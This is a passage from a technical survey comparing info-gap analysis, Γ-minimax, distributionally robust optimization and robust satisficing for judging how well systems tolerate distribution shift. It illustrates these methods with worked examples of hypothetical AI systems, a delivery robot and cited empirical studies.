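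The pair (A, 0.10) has a worst score of 0.10, because A meets the 1% limit at every p within 0.10 of the estimate. The pair (A, 0.20) has a worst score of 0, because the opponent can choose p = 0.25. The robustness values are therefore the highest worst scores, 0.18 for A and 0.36 for B. The proof is correct, but it undermines only the claim of novelty. A developer who wants to know how much shift a system tolerates gets the same number under either name.

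### A system that fails only in a narrow band

The objection about locality is more serious. Suppose a third system, C, usually works in a fast mode, in which its failure rate exceeds 1% once the novel share passes 0.10. When the share reaches 0.12, a monitor switches C to a slow, careful mode that keeps the failure rate below 1% at any share. C therefore breaks the limit only when p is between 0.10 and 0.12.

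C is acceptable on 98% of the range from 0 to 1, and A on only 23%. But C's ĥ is 0.05, the distance from the estimate to 0.10, so an info-gap analysis ranks A well above C. Sniedovich gives a similar example of two decisions with the same ĥ, one of which is safe over a much larger area.

The percentages also need care because they treat equal intervals of p as equally important, which is close to assuming that all shares are equally likely. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, A is acceptable on 79% of the range and C on 97%, so C still does better, but by a much smaller margin.

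Whether A or C is better depends on whether the change is gradual or sudden. If the novel share climbs from 0.05 by 0.01 a week, it has to pass through the band. C breaks its limit after five weeks, whereas A lasts for 18. This is what ĥ measures, because gradual drift reaches the nearest failure first. By the end of a year, however, C will have spent two weeks over the limit and A about 34. If the share jumps overnight from 0.05 to 0.30, C never breaks the limit, but A breaks it at once, with a failure rate of about 1.3%.

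A local measure of robustness suits a requirement that the system must never break while conditions drift slowly. It is a poor guide to sudden jumps or to the total time a system spends over its limit.

Moving the estimate shows when its quality matters:

| Best estimate of the novel share | ĥ for A | ĥ for B | ĥ for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
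| 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

(The requirement is 1%, and a zero means that the system has no margin or already breaks the limit at the estimate.)

A bad estimate makes ĥ wrong, but no estimate makes A more robust than B, because both failure rates rise steadily with p and A reaches the limit first. C, however, moves from last place to first when the estimate changes. Sniedovich considers it advisable, "if not imperative", to repeat the analysis around other estimates, and the example supports this advice. With one uncertain number this takes a few minutes, and plotting the failure rate over the whole range is better still, since the plot would show the band that makes C fail. With hundreds of uncertain quantities, neither check is likely to be complete.

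### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because its sets usually expand without limit as h grows and the analyst never assumes that the estimate is right. This doesn't answer the objection, because sets larger than U(ĥ) affect the result only by containing a failure. System C is an example of what the result can therefore hide.

Another reply is that worst-case methods have a different aim. A maximin analyst who believes the horizon is h chooses the system with the best worst outcome within it, while an info-gap analyst starts from the outcome the user needs and chooses the system that delivers it over the widest range. The two can disagree even when they share beliefs. Suppose the developer thinks the novel share could reach 0.15, so h is 0.10. The worst failure rates are then 0.69% for A and 0.56% for B, and maximin picks B. If the requirement is 0.4%, neither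 system can guarantee it at that horizon, but A meets it over a wider range (0.027 for A, 0.009 for B), so info-gap picks A.

Ben-Haim presents cases of this kind as an advantage, because the chosen action achieves the required outcome in more of the possible situations. That is reasonable for an investor who needs a certain return to survive and gains nothing from coming close to it. It is harder to accept for safety, because the developer in this example already believes a share of 0.15 is possible, and A fails more often than B at that share. A regulator would probably conclude that neither system is fit for deployment.

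Ben-Haim also holds that an info-gap analyst doesn't have to know the worst case. In early versions of this reply, the claim was that no worst case exists, since for any bad event a larger h allows a worse one. A later version, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), is that there may be a worst case but "one cannot know what it is". Sniedovich answers that a requirement has only two outcomes, met and broken, so every set has a worst case. He is right that each U(h) has one, and the calculation of ĥ depends on it, but Ben-Haim is also right in that the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which U(h) contains the truth.

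The example also has an overall worst case, because a share cannot exceed 1. Both systems break the 1% limit in that case, so an analyst who required protection against every possible share would reject both without learning how far either is from failing.

Ben-Haim concedes that one can always describe info-gap behaviour as maximin behaviour by supposing that the decision maker believes in a suitable horizon, but adds that real decision makers are not free to adjust their beliefs until the worst outcome becomes acceptable.

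### When robustness tracks the chance of success

A further reply is that greater robustness sometimes means a greater probability of success, even though nobody knows that probability. Ben-Haim's "proxy theorems" give conditions under which changing a decision in a way that raises its robustness, ĥ, never lowers its probability of meeting the requirement. Ben-Haim (2012) claims only that robust decisions are "sometimes good probabilistic bets", and Ben-Haim (2016) takes up the question of when they are in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*

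Ben-Haim (2024), in *Info-Gap Analysis of Estimation and Forecasting*, states a proxy theorem for a quantity that grows by a factor λ each period. This factor was constant in the past, but the forecaster has reason to think it could drift upwards by an unknown amount.

For example, suppose λ has been 1.05, the quantity now stands at 1, and the next forecast has to be within 0.06 of the truth. A forecast of 1.05 succeeds if λ is between 1.05 and 1.11, while a forecast of 1.10 succeeds if λ is between 1.05 and 1.16. The second forecast contradicts all the past data, but it tolerates a rise of 10.5% in λ, against 5.7% for the first. It is also at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution for λ, because it succeeds whenever the first does.

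The theorem requires that λ cannot fall below its historical value. If λ dropped to 1.02, the forecast of 1.10 would miss by 0.08 and the forecast of 1.05 by 0.03. The theorem also requires both forecasts to have some robustness.

The same reasoning applies to A and B. Under the 1% limit, A succeeds for any share up to 0.23 and B for any share up to 0.41, so B is at least as likely as A to meet the limit, however probable the different shares are. A and C can't be compared this way, because A succeeds at 0.11 and fails at 0.30, while C does the opposite. A larger ĥ therefore doesn't show which of these two is more likely to succeed, and the developer would need some assumption about the probabilities of the different shares.

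### The link with Γ-minimax

Info-gap is similar enough to worst-case methods that the two often lead to the same decision. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, worked out conditions under which info-gap must lead to the same decision as Γ-minimax, a rule for decision makers who can name a set of probability distributions but cannot choose between them. Γ-minimax selects the decision with the lowest maximum expected loss over the set.

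In their version of info-gap, each h has its own set of distributions, and the sets grow with h. Let L*(h) be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any available decision achieves at horizon h, and let L be the largest loss the user will accept. Info-gap with requirement L and Γ-minimax at horizon h select exactly the same decisions if:

- L*(h) = L, and
- L* is rising at h, meaning that its slope just to the right of h is positive.

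For A and B with a limit of 1%, the first condition holds at h = 0.36, and both rules select B. A developer who sets the 1% limit and maximises ĥ therefore acts like one who protects against every shift up to 0.36, without having to believe that shifts will stay that small. Designers who use distributionally robust optimization call this set of shifts an ambiguity set and choose its size first, whereas in info-gap the size follows from the requirement. This is an advantage when a law or contract already sets an acceptable failure rate and nobody can defend a figure for the shift.

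Troffaes and Gosling use small examples to show what happens when a condition fails. Suppose one decision has a worst-case loss of h up to h = 1 and 3 + h beyond it, and a second decision always loses one unit more. If the acceptable loss is 3, both have ĥ = 1, so info-gap treats them as equal, although the first is better at every horizon. The jump in the loss at h = 1 causes the tie. The loss of a robot that fails abruptly at 50 °C has a similar jump, so a developer should compare the losses of tied systems before choosing between them. When L* is flat, Γ-minimax is the method that can miss a difference. Suppose one decision loses nothing up to h = 1 and another loses nothing up to h = 2. At h = 1, Γ-minimax treats them as equal, while info-gap correctly picks the second.

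Their main example concerns how many animals customs officers should test in an imported herd of 250. Each extra test costs more than the last. An infection that gets through costs 10 million units, and a positive test means destroying the herd, which costs 100,000. The uncertain quantity is the probability r that any one animal is infected, and the set for horizon h contains every r from 0 to h.

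| Largest acceptable expected cost | Animals to test | Highest infection probability covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.00021 |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.00043 |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.00148 |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.00216 |

Officers who tolerate a higher cost should test more animals, because the looser limit extends the horizon to higher infection rates, at which more testing is worthwhile.

Troffaes and Gosling also looked for "maximal" options, those for which no other option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set. They proved that every info-gap decision is maximal as long as L* keeps rising, so under that condition a developer who follows ĥ will not pick an option that another beats under every distribution. But with infection probabilities up to 0.00148, every choice from 1 to 10 tests is maximal, and only the cost limit leads info-gap to select 10, the most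 cautious.

### Who decides what counts as one unit of shift?

The analyst chooses the nested sets. If only one quantity is uncertain, the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking. For example, measuring the novel share as a multiple of the estimate changes A's ĥ from 0.18 to 3.6 and B's from 0.36 to 7.2, so B still ranks higher.

With two uncertain quantities, the order can change. Suppose B, unlike A, relies on a sensor that may wear out, which would add an unknown amount to B's failure rate on routine tasks. The analyst has to decide how much wear belongs in the same set as a given change in the novel share. Let one unit of h stand for a change of one percentage point in the novel share.

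| Sensor wear per unit of h | ĥ for A | ĥ for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 18 | 26 | B |
| 0.05 percentage points | 18 | 10 | A |

Both rows use the same systems, requirement and estimates. They differ only in the exchange rate between the two kinds of change, and info-gap theory provides no way to set that rate if the developer knows nothing about how fast either will move.

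In a related example, Ben-Haim calculates the robustness, ĥ, of a beam of length L that breaks when the bending moment exceeds M. The best estimate of the load is zero. If the load may deviate from this by up to h at every point, ĥ = 8M/L². If the load is instead a sum of waves, and h limits their combined amplitude, ĥ is about n²π²M/L², where n is the number of half-waves in the longest one. For n = 2 that is about 39M/L², nearly five times as much. Ben-Haim takes the increase to show the value of knowing more about the load. That is fair if the engineer really knows that the load consists of such waves, but h measures something different in the two cases, so the two values of ĥ are not directly comparable.

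In *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models*, Ajenjo made the choice of uncertainty model explicit by plotting robustness and opportuneness curves for five models on two toy problems. An analyst preparing a safety case could do the same and report whether the preferred system changes from one model to another. If it does, the analyst has to defend the exchange rate with evidence about the world, which may be as hard to find as a limit on the shift.

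### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians doubt that a method without probabilities is necessary. They cite the complete class theorems, which go back to Wald. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The theorems show that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is the best response to some prior (a probability distribution expressing the decision maker's initial beliefs) or to a limit of such priors. An info-gap decision should therefore either match some Bayesian's decision or be open to improvement.

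The failure rates of A and B are linear in the novel share p, so B has the lower expected failure rate exactly when the expected novel share is above 0.091. A developer who picks B for its ĥ therefore acts like someone who wants few failures and expects the novel share to nearly double from 0.05. The objection is useful because it reveals this implied belief, and a developer who finds the belief absurd should reconsider the choice.

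In the cattle example, the two approaches give similar results. Troffaes and Gosling found that officers who expect an infection probability of 0.0016, with a standard deviation of 0.001, minimise their expected cost by testing 10 animals. That cost is almost exactly 3 million, the limit at which info-gap also gives 10. But if the officers halve their expected infection probability and keep the same standard deviation, the best number of animals to test falls to 6. The theorems prove that a suitable prior exists but don't show how to find it. For rare or new diseases, or for a drift rate that nobody has measured, the prior may be as much of a guess as Ben-Haim's best estimate.

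Ben-Haim also denies that info-gap implicitly assumes all cases in a set are equally likely, because the sets are compatible with infinitely many probability distributions and do not distinguish between them. This is correct for ĥ itself, but anyone who calls a large ĥ reassuring has made some judgement about probability.

### What ĥ can support in a safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that System B fails on at most 1% of tasks as long as the novel share stays within 0.36 of 0.05 and each kind of task stays as difficult as it was in testing. If the measured failure rates are right, this claim is true no matter how poor the estimate of 0.05 is or how likely the shift is, so neither Sniedovich's argument nor the Bayesian one refutes it.

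If the developer writes instead that B is safe because its ĥ is large, both objections apply. The claim depends on the novel share staying below 0.41, and ĥ is not evidence that it will. Ben-Haim accepts that someone has to decide "how robust is robust enough", and sees the analysis as support for that judgement. In a safety case, the judgement needs its own evidence, such as records of how fast the novel share has moved in similar deployments. At any steady drift rate, B's margin lasts about twice as long as A's. The developer can therefore choose between the two systems without knowing the rate, but cannot say how long the chosen one can safely run.

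## What does distributionally robust optimization guarantee, and who sets the radius?

Info-gap analysis calculates how much shift a system tolerates and leaves the developer to argue that the world will stay within that limit. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) works in the other order. The developer first decides how large a shift to guard against, then picks the system whose worst result over all such shifts is best. Kuhn and colleagues write the problem as:

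min over x in X, max over Q in 𝒫, of E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)]

- x is the decision and X is the set of options. The decision may be a choice between systems A and B, or the values of all the parameters in a neural network.
- Z is the situation the system meets, and ℓ(x, Z) is the loss that decision x incurs there.
- 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution the designer wants protection against.
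- E_Q is the average when situations come from the distribution Q.

The inner maximum is an option's highest expected loss under any distribution in 𝒫, and the outer minimum picks the option for which this is lowest. That value is an upper bound on the chosen option's expected loss, guaranteed only if the deployment distribution belongs to 𝒫. The bound applies to the average, so the loss in a single case can still be much higher.

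For systems A and B, let 𝒫 contain every mix of tasks within total variation distance r of the test mix, with each kind of task as difficult as it was in testing. Novel tasks make up 0.05 + r of the worst mix, so the worst-case failure rates are 0.00295 + 0.039r for A and 0.00385 + 0.017r for B.

| Radius r | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | DRO picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.295% | 0.385% | A |
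| 0.02 | 0.373% | 0.419% | A |
| 0.041 | 0.455% | 0.455% | Either |
| 0.10 | 0.685% | 0.555% | B |
| 0.36 | 1.699% | 0.997% | B |

The choice switches from A to B once r exceeds 0.041. A developer who sets r at 0.10 picks B and can promise a failure rate of at most 0.555% as long as the novel share stays at or below 0.15. If the share stays at 0.05, choosing B over A results in nine extra failures in every 10,000 tasks.

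### Reweighting old situations or adding new ones

Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first work of this kind, a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by those two values includes many distributions that enough data would rule out. Most later designs instead use all distributions within some distance of the observed data.

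One family measures that distance with a divergence, which depends on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each situation. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

If Q gives any probability to a situation that has none under P, the divergence is infinite. A KL set can therefore make old situations more or less common, but it can't add new ones. Suppose developers run 99% of the delivery robot's tests at 20 °C and 1% at 40 °C. A KL radius of 1.62 is enough to include a climate in which half of all runs take place at 40 °C, yet no radius, however large, includes a single run at 41 °C. (Total variation also belongs to this family, but it does allow new situations, with total probability up to r.)

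Wasserstein sets include new situations, and those closer to the old ones can have more probability. For a robot tested only at 20 °C, a radius of one degree covers either slight warming in every run or extreme heat in a few.

The developer has no data on how the system behaves in new situations, so they have to assume something about it. The usual assumption is that the loss is smooth, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it rises by at most r × L over the set. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for the type of Wasserstein distance used here, this bound is exact if the loss is also convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards.

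### How to compute the worst case

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one. A dual form replaces the search over distributions with a search over a number λ. For a Wasserstein set around n test cases z₁, …, zₙ, where c(z, zᵢ) is the distance from case zᵢ to situation z, the worst-case loss equals:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + the average over i of max over z of [ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ)] }

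An imaginary adversary can move each test case to a worse situation, but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance. For any distribution in the set, the average distance moved is at most r, so the average penalty is at most λr. The inner maximum limits the loss that remains after subtracting the penalty. Adding these two limits gives the expression in braces, which is therefore an upper bound on the average loss for every λ. The minimum over λ gives the lowest such bound.

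Suppose the robot has passed all its tests at 20 °C, works below 50 °C and fails at 50 °C or above. A failure counts as 1, and moving a run from 20 °C to 50 °C carries a penalty of 30λ. For a radius of one degree, the ceiling on the failure rate is λ + max(0, 1 − 30λ), which reaches its minimum of 1/30, or 3.3%, at λ = 1/30. In the worst climate, one run in thirty is at 50 °C and the rest are at 20 °C. The calculation works despite the jump in the loss, but only because the developer knows that failures begin at 50 °C.

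Kuhn and colleagues give a dual for divergence sets as well. In the KL case it simplifies to:

min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log(average of e^(ℓᵢ/λ)) }

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on test case i. The exponential gives the most weight to the cases with the highest losses, which is how the worst case arises. For system A and a KL radius of 0.01, the formula gives a worst-case failure rate of 1.35%, about 4.6 times the rate in testing.

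When the decision is also unknown, a common procedure is to find the best decision for a short list of situations, search for the situation in which that decision performs worst, add it to the list and repeat. The final figure is a guarantee only if the search finds the true worst situation. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) reports that the Wasserstein problem is computationally challenging except for certain kinds of loss and distance.

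Sampling the situations at random takes less computation, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that the decision is then guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only with high probability under the distribution that produced the samples. That brings back the kind of assumption DRO was meant to avoid. The number of samples needed also grows in proportion to the number of quantities the designer must choose, which would be a problem for a network with billions of parameters.

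### Where the radius comes from

A common method derives the radius from the sample size, n. Because the test cases are only a sample from P, the designer makes the set large enough to contain P with, say, 95% probability. In the standard result for Wasserstein sets, as Li and colleagues describe it, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d) for data with d > 2 dimensions. Halving the radius then takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions and more than 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. Later results achieve the much faster rate of 1/√n for linear models and, under further conditions, for others.

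This radius measures only how far P may be from the sample, so better rates don't help with future change. Li and colleagues note that most of these bounds require the radius to go to zero as the data grow. In their view, this makes DRO a remedy for overfitting (fitting the accidents of a sample) rather than for real shifts.

The example shows how such a radius can mislead. If a developer tests 100 tasks and finds five novel ones, the usual 95% margin on the novel share is about 0.043. With that radius, DRO picks B. If the developer tests 10,000 tasks and finds 500 novel ones, the margin falls to about 0.004 and DRO picks A. The extra tests make the estimate of the test mix more precise but provide no information about next month's mix. B is still the better system if the novel share later exceeds 0.091.

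The designer can also choose the radius by cross-validation, training with several radii on part of the data and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss on the rest. If both parts come from the same period and place, this again corrects only for sampling error. Holding out a later year or a different hospital is better, because the radius then reflects a real shift. This still assumes that future shifts will resemble past ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) warns that a radius tuned for average validation loss can fail when conditions change.

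Li and colleagues prove a bound that makes the tradeoff explicit. A DRO decision's excess loss in deployment is at most the sum of:

- L times the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest distribution in the ambiguity set,
- a penalty for caution, which grows with r, and
- a remainder that doesn't depend on r.

Earlier bounds only got worse as r grew, so they gave no reason to choose a large radius. In this bound, a larger r can help by reducing the first term, which is zero once the set contains the deployment distribution. But the best r depends on how far away that distribution is, which the developer doesn't know.

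For steady drift, the radius should be at least the drift rate multiplied by the time until the next review:

r = Δ × time between reviews

Suppose the developer reviews the novel share every four weeks. If Δ is 0.01 a week, r is 0.04 and DRO still just picks A. If Δ is 0.1 a week, r is 0.4 and even B's worst case is 1.065%, so neither system meets the 1% requirement. Because the drift rate is unknown, the right radius is unknown too, and somebody has to choose it. A developer eager to release A has an incentive to choose a small radius, which is a reason for a regulator or customer to set the radius and the review interval together.

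### When the worst case changes nothing

A larger radius doesn't always lead to a more robust choice. In the table above, the set contained only changes in the mix of tasks. Suppose the developer instead uses a KL set, which allows the probability of every individual task to change. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case failure rate is 1.35% for A and 1.55% for B, so DRO picks A. B's worst-case rate is not lower than A's at any radius, although B is much better on novel tasks.

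Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in general for divergence sets in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. When every failure counts as 1 and every success as 0, the imaginary adversary can only make failures more common. The original failure rate is the only thing about the classifier that affects how much more common they become. The classifier with the lowest failure rate in training therefore also has the lowest worst-case rate, unless the worst-case rate has reached 100%.

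Developers can't easily train on failures counted this way, so they use a smoother loss that also reflects how confident the classifier was. Hu and colleagues found that this doesn't generally solve the problem:

- With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, robust training has a solution that gives the same answers as the best classifier for the training distribution.
- With limited data and a restricted class of binary classifiers, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle with a "steeper" loss. A steeper loss gives more influence to badly misjudged examples, which makes the classifier sensitive to outliers.

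The first result depends on strong assumptions, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The second also applies to regression, where the output is a number, but it means something different there because developers usually care about the same loss in training and in deployment. A steeper loss may therefore bring real robustness, though outliers remain a danger.

A Wasserstein set can fail in a similar way. Suppose a shop loses $5 for every unit of demand it can't meet and $1 for every unit it can't sell. The worst case is a tiny chance of enormous demand, which adds $5 to the expected loss per unit of radius whatever the shop orders, so the best order is the same as without DRO. Li and colleagues mention this in a footnote and avoid it in their simulations by letting only the average demand change.

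These results are correct and consistent with the guarantee. If the deployment distribution is in the KL set of radius 0.01, A does fail on at most 1.35% of tasks. But the results show that a set allowing every kind of change may not help the developer choose between systems. Hu and colleagues concluded that designers should add assumptions about the structure of the shift, and much of the later work does so.

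### Protection for known groups

A simple structure is a list of groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assumed that the training data consist of known groups and that deployment may mix them in any proportions. Since the worst mixture is always a single group, the problem becomes:

min over x, max over groups g, of E_g[ℓ(x, Z)]

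No radius is necessary. Between systems A and B, this method picks B, which has the lower failure rate on novel tasks.

Sagawa and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimization on neural networks that tended to learn misleading shortcuts. In their Waterbirds dataset, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background and still misclassify waterbirds on land. Similarly, hair colour was correlated with gender in CelebA, and contradiction was correlated with words such as "never" in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

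At first, the group method brought little improvement except on Waterbirds. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce, and the errors appeared only on new examples. Results changed when Sagawa and colleagues used strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. In the version shown here, they did this by ending training early.

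| Accuracy on the worst group in testing | Ordinary training | Group method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The early-stopped group method had average accuracy one to four percentage points lower than ordinary training at standard settings. A heavy penalty on large parameters worked about as well on the two image datasets but didn't help on MultiNLI. Early stopping alone greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group in the image datasets, so the improvement came from combining it with the group method.

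The min-max formula applies to the training data, and a low worst-case loss there may not carry over to new cases. Even with the heavy penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. A developer would therefore need fresh test data from every group before claiming a guarantee. The method also does not protect against groups missing from the list or changes within a group.

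### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics often say that DRO guards against disasters that will never happen. Sagawa and colleagues make this complaint about divergence sets. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) say that Wasserstein sets may contain "highly irrelevant" distributions, meaning ones that are very unlikely to have produced the observed data and may strongly affect the expected loss. The shop's tiny chance of enormous demand is perhaps the clearest example.

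If sampling error is the only concern, there is good reason to exclude distributions that are unlikely to have produced the past data. That reason is weaker when the world may change, because after a large shift the deployment distribution may itself be very unlikely to have produced that data.

In Guo's test on 20 US stocks over 515 trading days, a cautious Wasserstein method centred on past returns earned 4.6% a year, compared with 6.9% from holding equal amounts of each stock, but its largest fall from a peak was 13% instead of 19%. Caution helped much more when the investor relied on a neural network's forecasts. An investor who trusted the average forecast would have lost 25% a year, while one who used a DRO method with the same network would have gained 27%. This is only one market over about two years, but it suggests that caution helps most when the forecasts are unreliable and the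 decision depends heavily on them.

Kuhn and colleagues defend the worst-case approach partly with evidence from psychology. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if the unknown urn might offer better odds. This preference helps explain why people want protection against unknown distributions, but a developer can't use it to decide how much protection to build in.

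*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested DRO more broadly, comparing 22 methods on seven shifts in census and traffic data, with over 86,000 model configurations. The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift, and the DRO methods' results varied widely with their settings. A later version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2026), concluded that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

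This is consistent with the min-max guarantee, because a method can do worse on most shifts and still have the best worst case. But it shows that the shifts DRO is designed for are often not the ones that occur. Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of datasets where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points from one to the other. In 87% of these pairs, more than half of the fall came from changes in the right answer for a given input. They suspect that missing variables are the usual cause.

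For example, a model trained to predict incomes in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well each person spoke English reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. The developers could not have learned that they needed this variable by choosing a different radius. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to find the answer.

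### Newer ambiguity sets

Recent designs try to exclude implausible distributions so that the radius can be large where change is likely and small elsewhere. An early example, *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), lets the designer name the variables that may change and limit how far they may move. In the paper's example, the ages of patients may differ between a city hospital and a rural one, while the effect of a drug at a given age stays the same. The set for systems A and B has this form, with the kind of task in place of age. The paper's method assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, and that nothing else in the model influences the variables that change.

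Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, use a full causal model, where an equation computes each variable from its causes plus random noise. Their set keeps the equations fixed and changes only the noise, which removes many unrealistic combinations of variables. As the sample grows, the radius needed to cover sampling error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The designer has to know the equations or estimate them from data, and there must be no hidden common causes. A tax reform that changed what a taxpayer's attributes indicate would alter an equation, so it would fall outside the set. If Liu and colleagues are right about missing variables, the assumption of no hidden common causes will often fail for the kind of data they studied.

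Papagoudis and Boskos divide the possible situations into regions and give each its own transport budget. Suppose a tenth of the delivery robot's runs are in the hills. Under an overall budget of one degree, the worst case could be that every hill run is ten degrees hotter and the city is unchanged. A separate hill budget of 0.1 degrees, averaged over all runs, limits the average rise in the hills to one degree. The designer has to choose the regions in advance. The budgets come from simulations over a chosen class of distributions, and nobody has yet proved how much data they need. The guarantee would not cover a real heatwave in the hills unless the hill budget were large enough to include it.

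Other designs build the ambiguity set from a forecasting model's errors. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) compares forecasts with outcomes that were not in the model's training data. If 80% of outcomes are above the forecast median, for example, the method moves the centre of the set upwards and rescales distances to match. In tests on artificial data and power outages, it produced better decisions than standard Wasserstein methods, including ones that retrained the forecasting model.

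Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid radius shrinks towards zero as the estimation errors vanish. The proof assumes that the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same distribution the decision maker faces. If conditions change after calibration, a developer with plenty of data could end up with a very small set around the old conditions.

Guo varies the radius over time, using a neural network that takes in recent market data and sets a larger radius when it predicts larger forecast errors. The average radius was about 31% smaller than the best fixed radius. Compared with that fixed radius, the return was slightly lower (26.3% a year against 27.5%) and losses on the worst days were almost the same. But the varying radius was supposed to cover the forecast error on about 90% of days and covered it on only 76%.

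Guo attributes this shortfall to deliberately trading some coverage for better returns and a smaller radius. Guo's own tests only partly support this explanation. Coverage stayed at about 75% without the penalty on large radii, and also without the training stage aimed at better investment decisions. The way Guo selected the model's settings may still have contributed, as may a change in the market after the calibration period. A learned radius can respond to warning signs that preceded large errors in the past, but it cannot allow for a change that comes without them.

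## Which robust method does better when the size of the shift is guessed wrong?

A developer who uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO) must choose a radius, and the real shift may be larger or smaller. With robust satisficing, the developer sets a target loss instead. Theory and simulations so far suggest that robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction of the shift but badly underestimates its size. DRO is usually better when the developer knows the size but not the direction.

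Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed the method in *Robust Satisficing* (2023). "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough outcome. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021), which builds on an earlier version, presents the method as a remedy for overfitting, but it can also be used against real shifts.

### From a target to a fragility

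The developer sets a target loss τ, then picks the decision x that allows the smallest k in:

E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)] − τ ≤ k × d(Q, P), for every distribution Q

Here P is the distribution in testing, d is a distance between distributions, and k is the fragility, the largest amount by which the loss exceeds the target per unit of shift. Like info-gap analysis, the method starts from a requirement. Its inequality covers every distribution, however far from P, whereas ĥ depends only on what happens up to the nearest failure.

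Suppose the target failure rate for systems A and B is 0.5% and only the mix of tasks can change. If the share of novel tasks rises by s, A exceeds the target by 0.039s − 0.00205. Dividing by s gives 0.039 − 0.00205/s, which is largest at the largest possible rise, 0.95, so A's fragility is about 0.037. The same calculation gives 0.016 for B, so the method picks B. B's failure rate is then at most 0.5% + 0.016s. For a rise of 0.10, this ceiling is 0.66%, and B's true failure rate would be 0.555%.

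| Target | k for A | k for B | Robust satisficing picks | Info-gap picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.039 | None | A | A |
| 0.4% | 0.038 | 0.017 | B | A |
| 0.5% | 0.037 | 0.016 | B | B |
| 1% | 0.032 | 0.011 | B | B |

B has no fragility value at the 0.3% target because it already misses that target in testing. At 0.4%, the two methods rank A and B differently, because B misses the target after a smaller shift than A does, but its failure rate then climbs less than half as fast as A's.

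A drawback of looking at the whole space is that distributions that will never occur can affect k. If the novel share could never exceed 0.3, the fragilities at a target of 0.5% would be 0.031 and 0.012.

For a Wasserstein distance, the fragility is the smallest penalty per unit of distance that keeps the average result of DRO's imaginary adversary at or below the target τ. For the delivery robot that passed every test at 20 °C and fails from 50 °C upwards, that average is max(0, 1 − 30k), where k is the penalty per degree. With a target of 1%, the fragility is 0.033, so the failure rate is at most 1% plus 3.3 percentage points per degree of shift.

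### The two methods can reach the same decisions

With this adversary, DRO minimises τ + k × r, where r is the radius and τ and k must satisfy the same constraint as in robust satisficing. A larger radius gives the fragility k more weight, so DRO accepts a higher τ to reduce k. Li and colleagues report a 2025 result by Wang, Ran and colleagues that, for Wasserstein distances and a convex objective, the two methods share one family of solutions. This means that for a given robust satisficing target, some DRO radius leads to the same decision.

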